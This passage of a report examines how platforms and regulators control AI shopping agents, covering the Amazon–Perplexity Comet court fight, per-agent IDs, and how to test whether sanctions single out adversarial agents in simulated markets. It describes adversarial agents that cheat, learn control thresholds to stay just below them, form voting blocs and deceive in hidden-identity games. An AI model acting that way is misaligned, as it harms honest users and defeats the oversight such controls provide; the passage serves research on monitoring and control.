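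Amazon could rely on a 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In a case between Facebook and a company called Power Ventures, the court held that a platform may shut out a third party even if users have willingly shared their passwords with it. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney became the first to apply this reasoning to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), and barred Perplexity from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). On this view, an agent needs consent from both the user and the site.

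The Ninth Circuit suspended the order on 16 March, the day before it was due to start (Digital Commerce 360, 2026), and vacated it on 4 August. The judges reasoned that the CFAA applies to whoever accesses a computer, and that the user did so here, using the assistant as a tool (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

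It is debatable whether Comet is a tool. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). A person who hires a shopper by telephone still chooses what to buy, but that does not make the shopper a tool. The EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, disagrees. It argues that the court was right on both the technical facts and the law because users, not Perplexity, operate the assistant.

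The ruling lifted a court order against Perplexity but did not oblige Amazon to serve anybody's agent. The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September. Ten days later, Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) gives Amazon's reasons. Amazon wants shopping agents to "operate openly" and to respect a seller's decision not to take part. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses Amazon's personalised pages. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see users' passwords or payment methods. Amazon evidently recognised Muse by signs other than self-identification.

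Amazon's block applies to everyone who shops through Muse, whatever they do there. That breadth fits the complaint about login details, because a flaw in how Muse stores them would affect all its users. As for the complaint about personalised pages, blocking Muse would protect a customer from harm only if they wanted the personalisation.

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin observes that both this complaint and the block on Muse rely on contract law rather than hacking law. The notice shown to Muse users says that an unauthorised agent breaches conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If a court accepts that argument, the customer could face a sanction, which is one way to penalise the principal behind an agent but an odd result in a dispute between two companies.

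On 20 November, Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended suit. The judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger's *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). Such a claim may avoid the problem that defeated the injunction, because an employee is not a customer. By 1 December, the judge had narrowed the suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has made a final decision on whether a user's agent is entitled to the user's access.

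### Identifiers for single agents

With Web Bot Auth, Amazon would have known that a request came from Comet, but not which of Comet's agents had sent it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan (2024) proposes giving each agent instance, such as one chat session, its own ID. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the ID to look up information attached to it. The proposal is modelled on aircraft identifiers, which can pick out a particular Boeing 747 and also give access to information about all 747s.

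With instance IDs, the shoe shop could bar the session that tested stolen cards and keep serving Basket's other customers. If the fault lay in the model, the shop could use the shared part of the record to find every instance with the same defect. Chan and colleagues later proposed binding an agent's identity to a legal person, which would let the shop trace the damage to whoever ought to pay for it. These measures let a site sanction agents more selectively, though they don't make agents honest.

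The same precision creates a privacy problem. If an agent shows one ID to a pharmacy, a bank and a dating site, the three can combine their records of its user. A new ID for every session prevents this but also gives an offender a clean record each time. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party keep the link between an ID and a person. This removes some of the conflict between privacy and accountability, provided that the third party doesn't leak the data or hand it over on weak grounds. Meunier and Major's ban on keys tied to individuals is a simpler way to protect users, but it means that sites can't single out an individual user.

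Identifiers also give power to whoever decides which ones to accept. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves so that it can refuse them, including agents that compare its prices with other shops'. Cloudflare, whose employee co-wrote the signing protocol, also sells the blocking services that give agents a reason to sign. The protocol has no central authority and leaves every decision to the site. But if thousands of sites delegate that decision to the same company, a place on its allow-list works like a licence to use much of the web, and a developer left off by mistake has to appeal to a company it may have no contract with.

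Small developers are the most likely to be left off a site's list of admitted agents. Meunier and Major say that their protocol serves small agents as well as large ones, and a key file is cheaper than a block of dedicated addresses, but it doesn't make a developer's name familiar to the site. If the site admits only names it knows, a newcomer has no chance to build a record there. The site could instead let each unknown signer fetch, say, 10 pages a minute and raise the limit with good behavior, but a scraper could then sign under 100 free subdomains and fetch 1,000 pages a minute from the start.

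Chan thinks IDs are most warranted where an agent can have a large impact, for example when it makes a payment or contacts a real person. A shop following this advice could let unidentified agents read its public pages at a modest speed and ask for an ID only at the checkout. Newcomers and anonymous users would lose much less than if the shop required IDs for all access, and the shop would still know whom to pursue over a stolen card. This approach would not satisfy a retailer who objects that agents skip the advertisements.

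## How to test whether a control is selective

A research group that builds its own market of AI agents could measure how selective a control is before anyone uses it on real businesses, because the group assigns the roles and so knows which agents are honest. A website can't calculate the burden ratio of its access rules, because it doesn't know which of the visitors it turned away were honest.

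### Four arms

The group would run the same market under four conditions, or *arms*:

1. no control
2. a blanket control, such as a limit on every agent's sales
3. the selective control
4. the same number of sanctions as in the third arm, given to agents at random.

Parts of this design come from published experiments. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared ungoverned firms with firms under enforced sanctions, and Yang and colleagues measured the sales that honest sellers lost under several penalty rules. The random arm and the matched comparisons below are additions that none of the experiments described earlier used.

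The random arm, which suspends the same number of agents by lottery, is included because suspending any agents, even honest ones, can reduce harm. Suppose a control suspends 20 of 200 agents and harm falls by 19%. Suspending 20 agents at random could reduce harm just as much, because it would leave about 90% of the cheats with 90% of their potential victims, and 0.9 × 0.9 is 81% of the original harm. The benefit of knowing whom to sanction is only the reduction beyond what the random arm achieves.

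The simplest way to match the selective and random arms is to run them in pairs. Whenever the selective control suspends an agent for three rounds, the paired run suspends a randomly chosen agent for three rounds at the same point. If the selective control tends to suspend busy agents, the random choice should be among equally busy ones. Otherwise, the effect of removing more trade would be mistaken for an effect of the control's detector.

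Random sanctions also change incentives. Their true-positive and false-positive rates are equal, so by Png's reasoning they deter nobody. Language-model agents might even cheat more once they see that honest work doesn't protect them. The gap between the third and fourth arms therefore reflects both better targeting and stronger deterrence. To measure targeting alone, the group could repeat both arms with scripted agents that don't respond to sanctions.

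### Why the burden ratio isn't enough

The numbers in this example are invented. A market has 180 honest agents and 20 adversarial ones, and each earns $100 a week. Without controls, the adversarial agents do $10,000 of harm a week. Harm is proportional to both the number of active adversarial agents and the number of active honest agents they can cheat. The blanket control cuts everyone's sales and the harm by 20%. The selective control suspends agents for a week, and the group tests it at a cautious and a strict setting.

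| Arm (invented results) | Adversarial agents suspended | Honest agents suspended | Harm stopped | Honest agents' total loss | Burden ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | undefined |
| Blanket control | 0 | 0 | $2,000 | $3,600 | 1 |
| Selective, cautious | 9 | 1 | $4,531 | $100 | 81 |
| Random, 10 suspensions | 1 | 9 | $975 | $900 | 1 |
| Selective, strict | 15 | 5 | $7,569 | $500 | 27 |
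| Random, 20 suspensions | 2 | 18 | $1,900 | $1,800 | 1 |

The cautious setting has three times the burden ratio of the strict one but stops 40% less harm. Switching to the strict setting costs honest agents another $400 and stops another $3,038 of harm, so it is the better choice if a dollar of cost to honest agents counts the same as a dollar of harm. Twenty random suspensions would have stopped $1,900 of harm, so targeting accounts for the other $5,669 stopped by the strict setting.

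Both settings use the same detector, so the burden ratio partly reflects where the operator sets the threshold. A fairer comparison holds either the harm stopped or the honest burden constant:

- **Equal harm reduction.** To stop as much harm as the strict setting, the blanket control would have to cut everyone's sales by 76%. This would cost honest agents about $13,600 instead of $500.
- **Equal honest burden.** If honest agents can lose only $500 in total, the blanket control can cut sales by just 2.8%. It would stop about $280 of harm instead of $7,569.

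The group can compare two selective controls in the same way, by adjusting each one's threshold until honest agents lose $500 and then checking which control stops more harm. It should choose the thresholds on one set of runs and measure the results on another, as Gosmar and Dahl did with their message detector. Otherwise, a threshold may look good only because it fits chance features of the first set.

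### What to vary

A control that works on one mix of agents may fail on another, so the group should vary at least six things.

| What changes | How to test it | Related published work |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | make 1%, 5% and 15% of agents adversarial | Ng and Shen added trolls in stages |
| Adversaries that learn the rule | let them practise against the control and keep what they learn | SWARM has threshold dancers, but they are scripted |
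| Replaceable identities | let expelled agents return free, for a fee, or not at all | Friedman and Resnick analysed this mathematically |
| Faulty agents | give some honest agents bugs that recur until their owners fix them | Johnson simulated broken agents |
| Honest agents whose work looks suspicious | include authorised data exports and behavioural twins of the attackers | Gosmar and Dahl used difficult benign messages |
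| Agents that change sides | turn some honest agents adversarial midway, and some back again | *DART* turned some agents malicious midway |

When agents switch between honest and adversarial, the group has to record each agent's type in every round, so that a suspension made while an agent was still honest counts as a false positive.

Testing every combination of the six factors, with two versions of each, would take 64 scenarios. With four arms and 10 runs per arm in each scenario, that is 2,560 runs. Changing one factor at a time from a standard scenario takes only seven scenarios and 280 runs, but it misses combinations that are worse than either factor alone. The group could add a few of the most likely combinations, such as adversaries that learn the rule and can also return under new names for free.

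### Results for each type of agent

Instead of market-wide totals like SWARM's, the group should report the following separately for honest, faulty, opportunistic and adversarial agents:

- **Harm:** how much each type caused, including accidental harm by faulty agents, and how much of it came before the first sanction.
- **Earnings:** the change from the matching run without a control. The average isn't enough. In the invented example, the strict setting costs the average honest agent $2.78, but five agents lose $100 each and the other 175 lose nothing.
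- **Exclusions:** how many agents the control suspended or expelled, how often, and for how long.
- **Delay:** the extra time agents need to finish a job. This includes agents that never broke a rule but had to wait for a check or for a suspended supplier.
- **Exit:** how many agents left by choice. The experiment can measure this chilling effect only if agents, or simulated owners, are able to leave.
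- **Time to reinstatement:** how long a wrongly excluded agent waited to return, and how many never did. If four agents return after a day and six are still out when the run ends, the average wait of those that returned is one day, but most of the group never came back.

The averages also need to include excluded agents. If they left out the five suspended honest agents, the remaining 175 would still earn $100 each, and the control would appear not to reduce honest agents' earnings. *AI Agent Economics* (2026), an experiment in which agents must earn energy to keep running, keeps all six original agents in its figures for each simulated world and counts the energy of terminated agents as zero.

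### How many agents and how many runs

If a control wrongly sanctions none of 300 honest agents in a test, the group can say with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate is below about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct results in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. In a marketplace with 100,000 honest agents, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 wrongful sanctions.

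If *n* independent agents produce no false alarms, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. To support a rate below 0.05%, which the message detector in the earlier example required, the group would need about 6,000 messages without a false alarm. One false alarm raises the number of agents needed for the 1% limit from about 300 to 473.

The same reasoning applies to the true-positive rate. A control that catches all 20 adversarial agents in a test could still miss up to 14% of such agents in the long run.

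These figures assume that agents are independent, but agents in the same run trade with one another, so one cheat can disrupt many honest agents at once and make them all look suspicious. They often run on the same model too. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a local economy with 100 language-model agents and completed 91 valid runs. Replacing the model changed every outcome they measured, while deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect. A control tested on only one model may therefore work differently on another.

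Statisticians can correct for this by dividing the number of agents by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of agents in each run and *r* is the correlation between their results, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 300 honest agents came from 10 runs with 30 in each. If *r* is 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so they count as only 77 independent agents and the upper limit on the false-positive rate rises to about 4%. If *r* is 1, they count as 10 agents and the limit is 26%.

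A test with no false alarms can't be used to estimate *r*, because every agent had the same result. The group could use the detector's suspicion scores instead, since these vary even when none is high enough to trigger a sanction.

Shared ownership is another source of dependence between agents in real markets. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites research that could establish only around 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook. That is about 88 agents per owner, so a sample of 300 agents from such a site might reflect the habits of just a few owners.

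The safest approach is to assign whole runs to the four arms and treat each run as one observation. *AI Agent Economics* similarly uses three independent worlds for each combination of model and condition. Its main experiment has 72 agents but only 12 worlds.

Random assignment within a run would require fewer runs. Regmi and colleagues used it when they gave 5,000 Nepalese rupees to 20 of their 100 agents. The recipients still had 96.7% of the money long afterwards, so it could have had little effect on the other agents. Sanctions are more likely to affect agents that weren't sanctioned. If the control suspends an honest seller, its customers may go to another honest seller. Suppose the first seller loses $100 and the second gains $100. Comparing them would show a gap of $200, although honest agents as a group lost nothing.

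### AgentCity's planned test

AgentCity, the governance design for agent economies, has an unusually detailed plan for a large test. In each run, 200 agents share a pool of resources and compete for tasks over 200 rounds. Their instructions make 60% cooperative, 25% self-interested and 15% adversarial. The plan compares four levels of governance: no rules, written norms, enforced contracts, and contracts combined with financial incentives and a simulated human judge. Each level is tested in 10 runs.

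At round 100, 15 more adversarial agents join. Ten are free riders, which try to benefit without contributing, and five form a voting bloc that submits identical rankings. At the same time, 20 agents with high reputations leave and a completed project fails its quality audit. If none of the departing agents is adversarial, the adversarial share rises from 15% to 23%.

Introducing attackers midway is a good way to test whether a control adapts. But AgentCity introduces all three disruptions at the same time, so nobody could tell which one caused a later fall in output. The paper acknowledges this and leaves the separate effects to later work.

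The plan has no random arm and no blanket control, so it can't be used to measure how much of any improvement comes from choosing the right agents. It breaks down the rate of deception by type of agent, but its planned charts of wealth inequality and economic participation cover the whole population. The simulated judge decides as fast as the software can run, so an honest agent frozen by mistake would wait much less than it would for a human decision. The plan includes having three people review 50 of the alerts to check the judge's accuracy.

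The voting bloc is easy to detect because its members vote identically. An additional analysis would make detection harder by having them agree only on their top three choices, or on a single proposal. The same people designed the attacks and the defences, and they concede that this probably makes the defences look better than they would against attacks from an independent team.

Ten runs may not be enough to judge whether the system can detect the bloc. The planned test is whether it does so more than half the time, at a significance level of 0.0083. The system would pass only if it detected the bloc in all 10 runs, because a system with a 50% detection rate would succeed in at least nine runs about 1.1% of the time, which is above the 0.83% threshold. If the true detection rate were 90%, the chance of 10 successes would be only 35%, not the 80% given in the plan.

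A planned check that the runs differ enough to count as independent also can't work as written, because it requires a typical scenario to produce at least three distinct outcomes, and each outcome is recorded only as success or failure.

The AgentCity paper reports no results yet. It describes the experiments as in progress and marks its results tables as pending. Small pilot studies with simplified contracts showed only that the test was feasible.

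The designers estimate that the 40 runs will cost $400 in model use, so a random arm of 10 runs would add $100. That looks low because it works out to 0.025 cents per agent per round, and Regmi and colleagues' agents used about 8,800 tokens (word fragments) per decision. Even at 10 times the estimate, the random arm would cost only $1,000.

### What official guidance asks for

Reid and colleagues wrote their framework, dated 10 August 2026, for the Australian government. It covers agents that work within one organisation, share an environment under agreed rules, or meet on the open internet.

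For shared environments, Reid and colleagues advise that the agreement require every organisation to take part in **joint testing**, in which their agents interact in a sandbox that resembles real use and the organisations share the results. The tests should include an agent that the testers have deliberately compromised. A four-arm test would then have at least one known adversary among real agents, whose intentions are otherwise uncertain. If joint testing isn't possible, an organisation can simulate the other side, for example with copies of its own agent, but Reid and colleagues warn that the results are less reliable.

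Their tiered responses start with limits on how fast agents can act and can end in a pause of the whole system. For a shared resource, total use triggers each step, so the response is blanket even if only a few agents are overusing it. They recommend keeping the triggers secret so that agents can't game them. Secrecy would stop an adversarial agent from aiming just below the limit, but it would also stop honest agents from knowing how to stay within it. A research group could test the same limit once kept secret and once published, and compare honest agents' losses.

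They also recommend monitoring the whole population for patterns such as synchronised price changes. In one of their examples, a marketplace automatically suspends sellers whose prices rise together. Honest sellers' prices may also rise together when a shared supplier raises its prices. A test of this control should therefore include runs where costs rise without collusion, and count the honest sellers it suspends.

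Reid and colleagues argue that agents on the open internet can no longer tell poor coordination from an attack. They cite a hidden-identity game in which agents playing deceivers won 70% of the time, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. They propose treating every unknown agent as untrusted, which is a blanket rule.

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that human review makes a system slower and harder to expand. But in their recommendations on joint testing, tiered responses and population monitoring, they don't ask operators to measure how much these controls hinder honest agents.

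*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its research priorities for policymakers include adversarial testing of several agents working together, monitoring groups of deployed agents to detect and shut down coordinated misuse, and real-time monitoring with the ability to intervene while an agent is running. According to the executive summary, risk-management practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched. The list of priorities doesn't include a sequence of responses from mild to severe or a measurement of how much controls hinder honest agents.

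Joint tests could supply that figure if the organisers also recorded lost earnings and how long reinstatement took. Companies might not want to share their agents' earnings with competitors, so an independent organiser could collect the data and publish only the totals for each type of agent.
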